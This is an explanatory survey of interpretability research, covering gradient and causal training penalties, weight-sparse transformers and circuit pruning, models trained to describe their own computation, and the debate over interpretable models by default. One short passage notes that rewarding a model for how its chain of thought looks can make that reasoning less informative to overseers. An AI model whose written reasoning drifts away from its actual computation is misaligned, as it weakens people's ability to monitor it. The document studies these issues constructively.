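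$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2.$$

Here $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert marked part $d$ of example $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the network's predicted probability for class $k$. The formula does not reward large gradients on the relevant parts, because a network that predicts with high confidence should have small gradients there too.

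In one experiment, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit in MNIST. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without the penalty got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% on test pictures without squares. They report that the penalty solved the problem.

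The researchers also made tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule. When they penalised gradients in the corners, the network learned the top-row rule instead. This required marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training step included some of them.

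If nobody knows which inputs to mark, the researchers train one network, mark the inputs to which it is most sensitive, and train another to avoid them. On the coloured images, this procedure found both rules, and a third network trained to avoid both did no better than chance. An expert can then inspect several accurate networks and choose the one with the most sensible reasons for its predictions, although she still has to recognise which reasons are bad.

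### Training with causal constraints

Sometimes the expert wants the network to use an input differently rather than ignore it. Ross and colleagues recall a model that predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma, because those patients had received better care. A doctor would want asthma to raise the predicted risk, so a penalty that pushes its effect to zero would not give the right correction.

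*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy et al., 2021) lets an expert specify how an input should affect the output. If $h(t)$ is the effect the network has learned for an input value $t$, and $g(t)$ is the effect the expert expects, a training penalty grows with the gap between their slopes, $h'(t)$ and $g'(t)$. In the paper's example, a network predicts body-mass index, and the expert expects it to fall as a person runs more miles each week. Suppose she expects a drop of 0.1 per mile and the network has learned a rise of 0.02. The slopes then differ by 0.12, and training reduces the difference.

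The expert must also decide whether she means the direct or the total effect. If running makes people hungrier, the total effect of an extra mile includes the effect of the additional food and is smaller than the direct effect. On twelve benchmark datasets, Kancheti and colleagues found that networks could keep the effects an expert wanted without losing accuracy. *Toward Explainable Deep Learning*, whose author also worked on this method, presents the method as the counterpart to measuring the effects that a network has already learned. However, if a scientist trains a network to match her beliefs about running, she cannot then cite the effects measured in that network as evidence for those beliefs.

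*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* uses *interchange intervention training* to impose causal structure on the inside of a network. Before training, the researcher writes a simple causal model of the task and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. Training then penalises differences between the network's output and the causal model's output after an interchange intervention, which copies a variable's value from the run on one input into the run on another.

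In the earlier example of two networks that add three numbers, swapping $h_1 = a+b$ gave the predicted output of 12 in Network A but left Network B's output at 6. Both networks have a task loss of zero, but the squared-error penalty for this swap is zero for Network A and 36 for Network B. Further training would push Network B to send the sum through $h_1$.

The paper tested the method on reading digits in a grid, following navigation commands, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In every experiment, the method did better than both data augmentation and training on additional labels. Geiger and colleagues later reversed the procedure in distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the alignment. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible map fitted afterwards can contain the algorithm itself, so fixing the alignment in advance has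 an advantage. But the researcher needs a causal model of the task, and nobody has one for most of what language models do.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used no causal model. They trained small language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. (This Gao is not the author of the 2026 survey.) Spreading one concept over many neurons is harder when a network has few connections, and the researchers hoped that the network would therefore keep concepts separate.

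They limit the number of non-zero weights directly instead of adding a penalty. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The limit starts out loose and tightens over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. It has the same role as $\lambda$, since a stricter limit makes the circuits simpler and the model worse. They also tried a smooth penalty on the number of non-zero weights, but it led to slightly higher losses at every level of sparsity.

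The models learned from Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations. In one task, the model chooses a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it has to determine whether a variable holds a set or a string, and so whether `.add` or `+=` comes next.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well enough:

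1. Give every node a switch. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which an attention head or layer reads or writes.
2. If a switch is off, freeze the node at its average activation over the training text. This is *mean ablation*.
3. Train the switches, but not the model's weights, to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low.
4. Keep the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

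Circuits from the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuit while keeping everything else caused performance on the task to collapse.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and people can read all of it. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The task uses only 9 of the 41 connections these components have to the rest of the network.

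A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested inside another, with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Understanding this mechanism makes it possible to predict errors on long lists, because extra text lowers the average. In an invented example, two open brackets in 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, but in 40 pieces they give only 0.05. If the threshold is 0.1, the model will close the longer nested list with one bracket instead of two.

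When tested on long lists, the complete model made exactly this mistake. Unmatched brackets in a comment could also cause errors. Even dense models of similar ability failed on long lists. The failure on long lists is better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit, because the explanation predicted it and nobody had used it to find the explanation.

However, Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they interpreted because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a working day interpreting each by hand. They could only partly explain the circuit for variable types. Some nodes in the string circuit change meaning on other text, and circuits for harder tasks contain more nodes with mixed meanings.

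The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. Better software could reduce this, but modern chips are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, so they handle scattered non-zero weights less efficiently. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

Making a model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret. But the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to look there for patterns that also occur in stronger models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls the project "a very ambitious bet". Leo Gao has since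 written, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that he considers having to train special models a downside but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

### Single neurons and single weights

A circuit explains what part of a model does in one task, but the same part may do something else in another. Two studies from 2026 therefore looked at neurons and weights across all kinds of text.

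Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activations instead of the weights. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each of its wide layers, and only the 8 most active can pass on a signal at any moment. A language model described what each of 100 neurons responded to, and then used the description to predict where that neuron would be active:

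| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.866 |
| Dense, equally good at predicting text | 0.605 |
| Dense, equally wide | 0.667 |
| Guessing | 0.500 |

Two of the same researchers had shown that even partly random sparse autoencoders can score 0.87 on a test of this kind, so 0.866 is less impressive than it looks. The comparison with dense models still matters. Using the model's own neurons also avoids the main problem with the autoencoders, which was doubt about whether their features belonged to the model.

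The researchers then looked for circuits behind single predictions. For a story about a hungry boy who "went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to retain 95% of the probability of "eat". Without those neurons, the model still gave "eat" a fifth of its original probability, so other parts of the model could also contribute to the prediction. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons also reached 95%, and the median was 12.

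This model's neurons are known, so it can also be used to test other methods. An autoencoder trained on one layer's output found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.465 to the real ones. A *transcoder*, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. That is still far from a perfect match, even though both methods had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

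Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights. Their program sets a weight to zero and finds the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and writes short computer functions that state when the weight matters, for example when the current word is "import" or "from". The program then restores the weight only where a function says it matters, and measures how much of the damage this repairs:

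$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with the weight partly restored} - \text{normal loss}}{\text{loss without the weight} - \text{normal loss}}.$$

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight in the predicted places brings the loss down to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. The program also restores the weight everywhere *except* in those places. This should barely lower the loss, because otherwise the weight matters in places the function doesn't cover. A weight passes if the recovery is at least 0.75 in the predicted places and at most 0.25 elsewhere, and the function covers no more than half of the text.

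The researchers tested OpenAI's sparse model and two models trained on simple stories by Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The fourth model was Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. These are the shares of non-zero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
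| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The strict test required a weight's average score to be reliably high over all ten samples. Most of the apparent successes in dense models disappeared under this test, so the advantage of sparse training is real. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 12% to 31% for sparse models. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not affect the order of the four models.

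Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strict test. Some of these may have a clear role that a short function cannot express, such as responding to any mention of a person. A function that passes explains only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes.

### Sparse circuits from ordinary models

Because sparse training takes so much compute, OpenAI suggested extracting sparse circuits from dense models instead. Gao and colleagues first tried this with *bridges*, small trained maps that translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect.

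*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second model by approximating each weight matrix of a trained network as the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. To see why this can help, suppose a layer has 10 outputs, each the sum of the same 10 inputs. Connecting them directly takes 100 non-zero weights. Adding an intermediate unit that sums the inputs and sends the result to every output reduces this to 20, and the unit has an obvious meaning. $A$ determines the inputs to each intermediate unit, and $B$ determines which outputs it contributes to. The method searches for factors that reproduce the layer's outputs on typical text with a limited number of non-zero weights.

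The researchers replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small this way. The small errors added up, and the loss on new text was 3.90. Adjusting the remaining weights lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model they trained from scratch. Their method used 20.6 million pieces of text, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used for the sparse model.

This comparison does not show whether circuits like OpenAI's can be found with little compute. About a third of the weights remained non-zero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models. The researchers used their own sparse model for the comparison, and removing its supposed circuit did little or no harm on two of four tasks, which suggests that it was a weak baseline. The adjusted network is also no longer GPT-2, so a circuit found in it may not exist in the original.

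The method scales further than sparse training. Yan and colleagues applied it to a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and found circuits with fewer connections than competing methods did. But replacing one matrix is much easier than replacing them all. Arora, Wu and colleagues question whether new units are necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that the ordinary neurons of dense models describe circuits about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do.

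### Low penalties without understanding

No formula measures understanding directly, so researchers penalise a *proxy*, a measurable quantity they expect to correlate with it. Training lowers the proxy by any available means, including some that don't make the network easier to understand.

The gradient penalty gives a simple example. Let $w$ be 1 if a picture has a watermark and 0 if it does not, and let part of a network compute

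$$s(w) = \mathrm{ReLU}(10w - 5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(10w - 6).$$

The signal is $s = 0$ without a watermark and $s = 5 - 4 = 1$ with one. The gradient is zero in both cases because the curve rises only between 0.5 and 0.6, so the network receives no penalty for depending completely on the watermark. Removing the watermark and running the network again would reveal this dependence immediately.

Small circuits are also a proxy for interpretability. Drori repeated the OpenAI experiments on simple English sentences and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones. He then ran the pruning program on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, which used "he" and "she".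 Since learning the nonsense task would not have helped the model in training, the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

Drori also tested sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". If the two people always have different genders, a model can get the pronoun right either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first method works for two men or two women. The complete model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must mostly have matched the first name. He ran the pruning program 100 times on mixed pairs only, and 77 runs produced a circuit with a low enough loss. Many of these circuits were small and readable but almost always wrong about two people of the same gender, so they described a method that the model does not use.

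This is partly because the model rescales its activations before the final step. If pruning removes most of the signals, the rescaling amplifies the few that are left, which can then determine the answer alone. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They also became more faithful in one model but less faithful in another.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but takes no position on whether sparse training is a good idea. He had also used zero ablation instead of mean ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that this made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues concede that their own circuits fail stricter tests, in which researchers replace the supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other text instead of an average. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because the circuit correctly predicted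 an error of the complete model. One researcher who commented on Drori's post recommends removing random or deliberately unfavourable selections of the parts outside the circuit, so that their effects can't cancel out.

The same problem affects models trained to explain other models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the kind of replacement model behind Anthropic's attribution graphs. In a toy network whose steps are known, the replacement model could give the right outputs while turning a chain of several steps into a sum of direct connections. If this happened with the question about Dallas, the graph would show only a direct link from Dallas to Austin, even if the original model had first identified Texas. A step missing from such a graph is therefore weak evidence that the original model skipped it.

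Rewarding a model for how its written explanations look can also make them less informative. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that during reinforcement learning its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

### Training models to describe their own computation

A safer approach is to reward a model when its explanation agrees with a separate measurement of what the model does. Barez and colleagues call work in which models interpret themselves *introspective interpretability* and list it as one of six orientations in the field. One hypothesis behind it, *privileged access*, is that a model can report things about its internals that an outside observer could not easily learn.

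To check such reports, researchers need to know what the model actually learned. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) ensured this by training GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices, for example between flats, according to randomly generated preferences. A model might learn to value natural light twice as much as quiet surroundings. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute and compared the answers with the learned weights. The reports were fairly accurate. Training the models on correct reports improved their accuracy, even for decisions that this training did not cover.

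This tests what drives a model's choices without requiring a look inside the model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) went further in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using existing interpretability methods to produce the right answers. They trained models to describe what an internal feature represents, what would happen after an intervention on their activations, and which parts of the input had influenced an output. For the last of these, the training data came from editing the input, which is also how researchers test a model's stated reasons.

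With tens of thousands of examples, the models gave useful answers to new questions. Each model generally explained itself better than another model could explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This is some evidence for privileged access, since general skill at writing explanations would have favoured the more capable model.

The descriptions can only be as good as the measurements used to train and check them. If an intervention changes the output through a dormant pathway, a model that correctly predicts the result has not described how it normally computes the answer. If the label for a feature is merely plausible, training teaches the model to repeat it. A stronger check would be to take a network with a known mechanism, such as one built by interchange intervention training, and test whether its description matches the mechanism on inputs not used in the training.

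## The case for interpretability by default, and the objections

Sparse training lets developers build models that people can at least partly read. Interpretability by default means that developers should use such a model unless they can justify an opaque one. A bank that lends on the basis of a short points table has made a *design choice*, whereas a *default* would apply to every bank, including when nobody has compared the options.

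*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues for a strong form of this default, in which developers should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless absolutely necessary, and says this is probably never necessary. It exempts low-stakes uses such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. It also criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model, since without trying they can't know whether they needed a black box.

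The paper uses "black box" for both models that are too complicated to follow and models that their owners keep secret. Complexity and secrecy need different remedies. A credit agency can publish a secret points table, but an applicant would learn nothing from the published weights of a large neural network. The dispute over interpretability by default is mostly about complicated models.

### Rudin's argument

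Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that attempts to explain opaque models prolong bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and that developers should build inherently interpretable models instead. She said more about accuracy in an August 2026 interview, which Scallan (2026) published as *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. Her case has four premises:

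- High-stakes decisions need faithful explanations.
- Nobody can guarantee that a post-hoc explanation is faithful.
- An interpretable model of about equal accuracy usually exists.
- Finding that model costs an acceptable amount.

If an interpretable model is as accurate as a black-box model and costs no more, even a small benefit from faithful explanations is reason enough to prefer it. If it makes more mistakes or costs more, that benefit has to outweigh the extra mistakes or expense.

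### Whether testing can replace explanation

Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it helps, even though nobody fully understands how it works. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a similar argument about AI from Watson and colleagues, who hold that doctors must use whatever technology leads to the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. If one model finds 92 of 100 tumours and an interpretable one finds 88, a hospital that insists on the interpretable model misses four more tumours. The experiments on human decisions give it little reason to expect that explanations will make up the difference.

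This is a serious objection, but it depends on rigorous testing. Drug makers have to run controlled trials before they can sell a drug, and a developer who cites drugs as a precedent should meet the same requirement. The tests also have to cover the conditions in which people will use the model. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a neural network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network did very well at first, but its performance fell sharply on images from elsewhere. It had been relying on traces of a particular X-ray machine, which was in an intensive care unit and used mostly for high-risk patients.

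Rudin's supporters can point out that a readable model might have exposed this shortcut before anyone tried it in another hospital. But a test of outcomes revealed the problem, so the case also supports testing in more than one hospital. Testing would have missed the shortcut only if every test hospital had kept its sickest patients near a recognisable machine.

Outcome tests can't help someone contest a decision about herself. Even if a lender shows that its model is right about 90% of applicants, an applicant whose savings the lender recorded wrongly won't know that she should complain. The lender also can't check its refusals against outcomes, because it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. The need for faithful explanations is therefore easier to defend for loans and criminal sentences than for diagnoses that a biopsy can later confirm.

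### Approximate explanations with known errors

In a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Rudin writes that explanations of black boxes are often unfaithful, particularly in medical imaging, and that people should not generally trust them. She names SHAP and LIME. LIME uses a simpler model to imitate a black box near one input.

If a simple imitation matched the opaque model on every input, for the same reasons, the opaque model would be unnecessary. So any imitation worth having alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. But this argument doesn't apply to explanations with a narrower purpose, such as a counterfactual explanation of one loan refusal, which the lender can check exactly by running the model again.

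An imitation may also be acceptable if its error is known. Suppose a short list of rules gives the same decision as a lender's neural network for 95% of applicants. The lender can run both on each applicant and withhold the explanation if they disagree. But even when both refuse an applicant, the rules may do so because of her debts and the network because of her postcode. Agreement on 95% of decisions therefore doesn't show that the reasons match. A supporter of pragmatic interpretability might still accept the rules for a purpose that depends only on the decisions, such as estimating how many people a new policy would affect.

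The more closely the lender's explanatory rules imitate the network, the harder it is to argue that the network is worth keeping. If the two disagree on 5% of applicants, their accuracies can differ by at most five percentage points. For example, if the network is right 80% of the time, the rules are right between 75% and 85% of the time.

Interpretable models also take work to explain. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations people read off a decision tree can contain any number of irrelevant conditions. A tree might first test whether an applicant has savings of at least 3, and then on both branches approve her only if her income is at least 4. An applicant with savings of 5 and an income of 3 would read that the lender refused her because her savings are at least 3 and her income is below 4, although her savings made no difference. The article proposes computing explanations with no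 superfluous conditions, which it reports a computer can do very efficiently for decision trees. These explanations are guaranteed to be correct, the advantage Rudin claims for interpretable models, but they have to be computed rather than read directly off the tree.

### Rashomon sets and noisy data

The claim that an accurate interpretable model usually exists rests largely on *Rashomon sets*. A Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

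$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models being considered, $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, $f^*$ is the model with the lowest error, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error the user will tolerate. If the lowest error is 20% and $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point, the set contains every model whose error is at most 21%. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

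Rudin told Scallan that when many different models are accurate, some of them are often simple. Suppose one model in 1,000 is simple enough to read, and simple models are as likely to be accurate as complicated ones. The chance of finding at least one simple model is then about 1% among ten accurate models and over 99% among 5,000.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that simplicity and accuracy are unrelated. To compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, a model has to combine the inputs. A model that gives each input its own points and compares the total with a cutoff gets at most three of the four cases right, however many neural networks compute XOR accurately. But "exactly one of the two" is also a simple rule, so whether a simple, accurate model exists depends on which kinds of model the developer counts as simple.

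Rudin's reason for optimism about lending, criminal justice and health care is that their data are noisy. Say that a complicated rule perfectly describes who *ought* to repay a loan, and that a simple rule agrees with it on 95% of applicants. Bad luck and good luck then reverse the outcome for a share $\rho$ of applicants, whichever rule fits them. The simple rule is right when it agrees with the complicated one and luck doesn't intervene, or when it disagrees and luck does. Its disadvantage is therefore $0.05\,(1 - 2\rho)$:

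| Outcomes reversed by luck | Complicated rule | Simple rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| 20% | 80% | 77% | 3 points |
| 40% | 60% | 59% | 1 point |

With limited data, a developer may not even find the complicated rule, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns instead. Rudin says she and her collaborators have several proofs that, under very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complicated ones on noisy data.

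Her practical evidence comes from working on New York's power grid with the utility Con Edison. The records included barely comprehensible trouble tickets and cable installations dating back to the 1880s. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes. This is one project, described by an advocate. A black box might also have improved with the corrected data, but the engineers found the corrections because they could read the simple model.

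Rudin also says that the point is obvious from standard benchmark datasets for such problems, although the interview gives no figures. In the published version of her 2018 paper, she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. One model that is both accurate and readable is enough to disprove a necessary conflict, but the case for interpretability by default depends on such models being common.

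A large Rashomon set also creates a problem, because the bank's choice between two equally accurate, readable models can determine who gets a loan. Two models that each classify 80% of applicants correctly can disagree about up to 40% of them, if their errors fall on different people. Rudin sees this as an opportunity, because the bank can look for a model that is also fair. She also recommends checking which variables matter in all the good models, since a variable that matters in one may not matter in another.

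### Images and language

The argument from noise is much weaker for photographs. People rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a horse, so a simple rule that fails on 5% of pictures loses nearly five percentage points of accuracy. Text is harder to predict because many words could come next, but developers train language models on so much of it that they can detect and use very small improvements in prediction.

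Pixels and word fragments also make poor inputs for a simple model. A points table works for loans because applicants already understand income and savings. A table with points for each pixel would be just as simple mathematically, but nobody could learn anything from it. Researchers therefore have to create meaningful units, such as the concept of whiskers in a picture of a cat, before they can build a readable model.

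### Five needs and two architectures

Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, start from the people who use a model's predictions to make decisions. They say that these people need explanations with five properties:

- *Real-time*: the explanation arrives within seconds.
- *Accurate*: it reflects how the network decides, or at least comes with a level of confidence.
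- *Actionable*: someone can do something useful with it.
- *Human-interpretable*: people outside computer science can understand it.
- *Consistent*: similar cases get similar explanations.

Swamy and colleagues find that post-hoc methods do badly on all five. The methods often take tens of minutes, rarely include a measure of certainty, and can give very different results when run with a different random seed. If the inputs are columns of numbers, the explanation is in terms of those columns, whether or not that helps the user. The researchers propose making neural networks themselves interpretable rather than returning to decision trees, because they expect people to keep preferring large neural networks.

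One of their two designs, InterpretCC, selects a small group of inputs for each case and passes only those to a specialised sub-network. For a loan, it might select only income and savings. Swamy and colleagues say that this guarantees an accurate explanation, but it guarantees only which inputs the sub-network received. The sub-network can still combine them in ways that nobody understands. And if the part that selects the inputs has access to postcodes, it could send applicants from some areas to a harsher sub-network while the explanation lists only income. Swamy and colleagues concede that the explanations may not be actionable, for instance when they refer to the cell nuclei in a breast cancer sample.

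The other design, I2MD, compares snapshots of a model during training to see which skills it has acquired and which it lacks, so that developers can add suitable data. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow and that its accuracy depends on how broad the diagnostic tests are. I2MD is mainly a way to study an ordinary network as it learns, so it hardly supports the conclusion that the network's architecture has to change.

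The five needs don't equally support interpretability by default, because better post-hoc tools could meet some of them. Faster software could produce post-hoc explanations in real time, and fixing the random seed would remove one source of inconsistency. Accuracy is the only need for which interpretable architectures have an advantage that post-hoc tools might never match.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

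Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make a bolder claim, that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. They imagine a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time. A model is interpretable for this user if it meets three conditions:

- The model and the user mean the same thing by each concept. If an apple gets bigger, the model's score for "size" must go up.
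- The output depends only on the concepts. Changing the background of the picture must not change the answer if no concept changes.
- The model combines the concepts in a way the user can follow, which rules out a rule with a thousand conditions.

Barbiero and colleagues accept that these conditions cost information. The concepts come from the input, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the input does, and usually they contain less. To recover the rest, they add a second component, the *residual*, which can use the entire input $z$:

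$$f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z).$$

The readable part $F$ uses only the concepts $c(z)$ and is trained as if the residual $r$ did not exist. The residual is trained to correct $F$'s mistakes. This prevents the residual from learning what $F$ could predict from the concepts. The researchers also want a change in a concept to have the same effect with and without the residual. Suppose $F$ gives a picture a score of 2.0 for "apple" and the residual adds 0.7 because of the texture. If removing the concept "round" lowers $F$'s score to 1.5, the total should fall from 2.7 to 2.2.

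To test the idea, they trained five small language models on text based on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, opaque | 4.21 million | lowest |
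| Concepts only | 4.92 million | over ten times that of the opaque model |
| Concepts with the residual described above | 6.02 million | closest to the opaque model |
| The same model with its residual switched off | – | similar to concepts only |

The other two models had different residuals and did slightly worse than the best one. The abstract says the new models "match" opaque ones, but the results section makes the weaker claim that residuals close most of the gap. The best interpretable model also had 43% more parameters than the opaque one, which may explain some of its success.

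The main problem is that the successful model predicts well only with the residual, which nobody can read, and very badly without it. The residual can also change the output while every concept stays the same, so by the researchers' own definition only the concept part is interpretable. The experiment shows that an accurate model can contain a readable part, but not that the readable part can predict well on its own.

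The design does give people more control. With an unrestricted residual, changing a concept had only about a third of the effect it had in the concepts-only model. The new residual preserved most of the effect, and switching on a group of concepts more than doubled the probability of related words. Someone who wants to steer a model may find this control more useful than a complete explanation.

It is uncertain whether any of this holds for large models. Steerling-8B, a concept-based language model with 8 billion parameters, is about 800 times the size of the largest model in the experiment. Barbiero and colleagues found that almost all of each of its predictions depended on about 500 of its 33,000 supervised concepts, which is still far too many for a person to follow. Keeping only the 16 most active concepts made the predictions worse.

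Two surveys from 2026 are more cautious about the trade-off. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write that interpretable designs "typically underperform" black boxes on large, complex tasks, though they cite only one paper, from 2024, for this. Gao and colleagues, who surveyed interpretable designs for language models, think that performance and interpretability need not exclude each other, but that the restrictions that make models interpretable may still limit what they can learn. They add that researchers have tested most designs only at small or moderate scale. They report, for instance, that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which people can plot every connection as a curve, often train unstably and fall behind standard networks as they grow. Neither survey measures the performance gap, and for most designs nobody has measured it in models as large as current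 commercial ones.

### Who pays for interpretability

Building an interpretable model for a table of loan applications may take an analyst a few extra weeks. Interpretable language models can require much more extra work from computers. OpenAI's weight-sparse models, for example, need at least 100 times as much computing power as equally capable ordinary ones.

Models with named concepts also need labels. If a doctor takes five seconds to judge whether one concept applies to one scan, labelling 10,000 scans for 50 concepts takes her almost 700 hours. Developers can have another AI model do the labelling, but its labels may be unreliable. Barbiero and colleagues compared how three vision-language models ranked pictures of digits in different shades of red. The models disagreed with one another in most cases and often got the order wrong. Two of them could change their answer when the same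 two pictures swapped places.

The researchers repaired the worst of the three without retraining it. They arranged example pictures from least to most red, matched each new picture to the most similar example, and got a perfect ranking. But someone had to supply the right order, which is easy for red but much harder for "suspicious lesion".

Competition makes developers reluctant to bear even modest costs for interpretability. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* argues that companies have invested heavily in black boxes, which take little effort to build, and therefore have an incentive to sell post-hoc explanations as an alternative to interpretable models. A company that builds an interpretable model bears the full cost, while many of the benefits go to applicants and regulators. Competitors may also be able to copy a short formula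 more easily than a large network.

A rule for all companies would remove much of this disadvantage, at least within one country. The same paper says that finance has widely resisted black boxes and that a US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, recently formalised this in its guidance on model risk. An industry can therefore prefer interpretable models despite competition. A developer of language models seems less likely to accept a hundredfold increase in computing costs unless all its competitors did the same.

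### Requiring interpretable models by law

The explanation rights in European law don't specify which kind of model a lender must use. A stricter law could forbid opaque models for high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. This would avoid the objection about missed tumours, because a hospital could keep an opaque model that performed better, but somebody would have to establish whether it did.

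A lender could never comply with a law that required it to prove that no accurate, readable model exists, because no search can rule one out. If the lender only had to say it had found none, it would have little reason to look. The law could instead require a documented search and let outsiders submit competing models, since one accurate, readable model is enough to prove that such a model exists. Outsiders would need access to data about real applicants.

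It would also need a margin, since two models almost never perform identically. Suppose that a regulator tests both on the same $n$ cases, and that exactly one of them is right in a share $q$ of these cases. If their accuracies are similar, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{q/n}.$$

With $q = 10\%$, a test on 500 cases has a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, so the regulator could easily find "no significant difference" even if one model was two points better. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 3,800 cases, and to a tenth of a point about 384,000. A test too small to settle the question favours the interpretable model if the lender must show that its opaque model is better, and the opaque model if the regulator must show that the two are equal.

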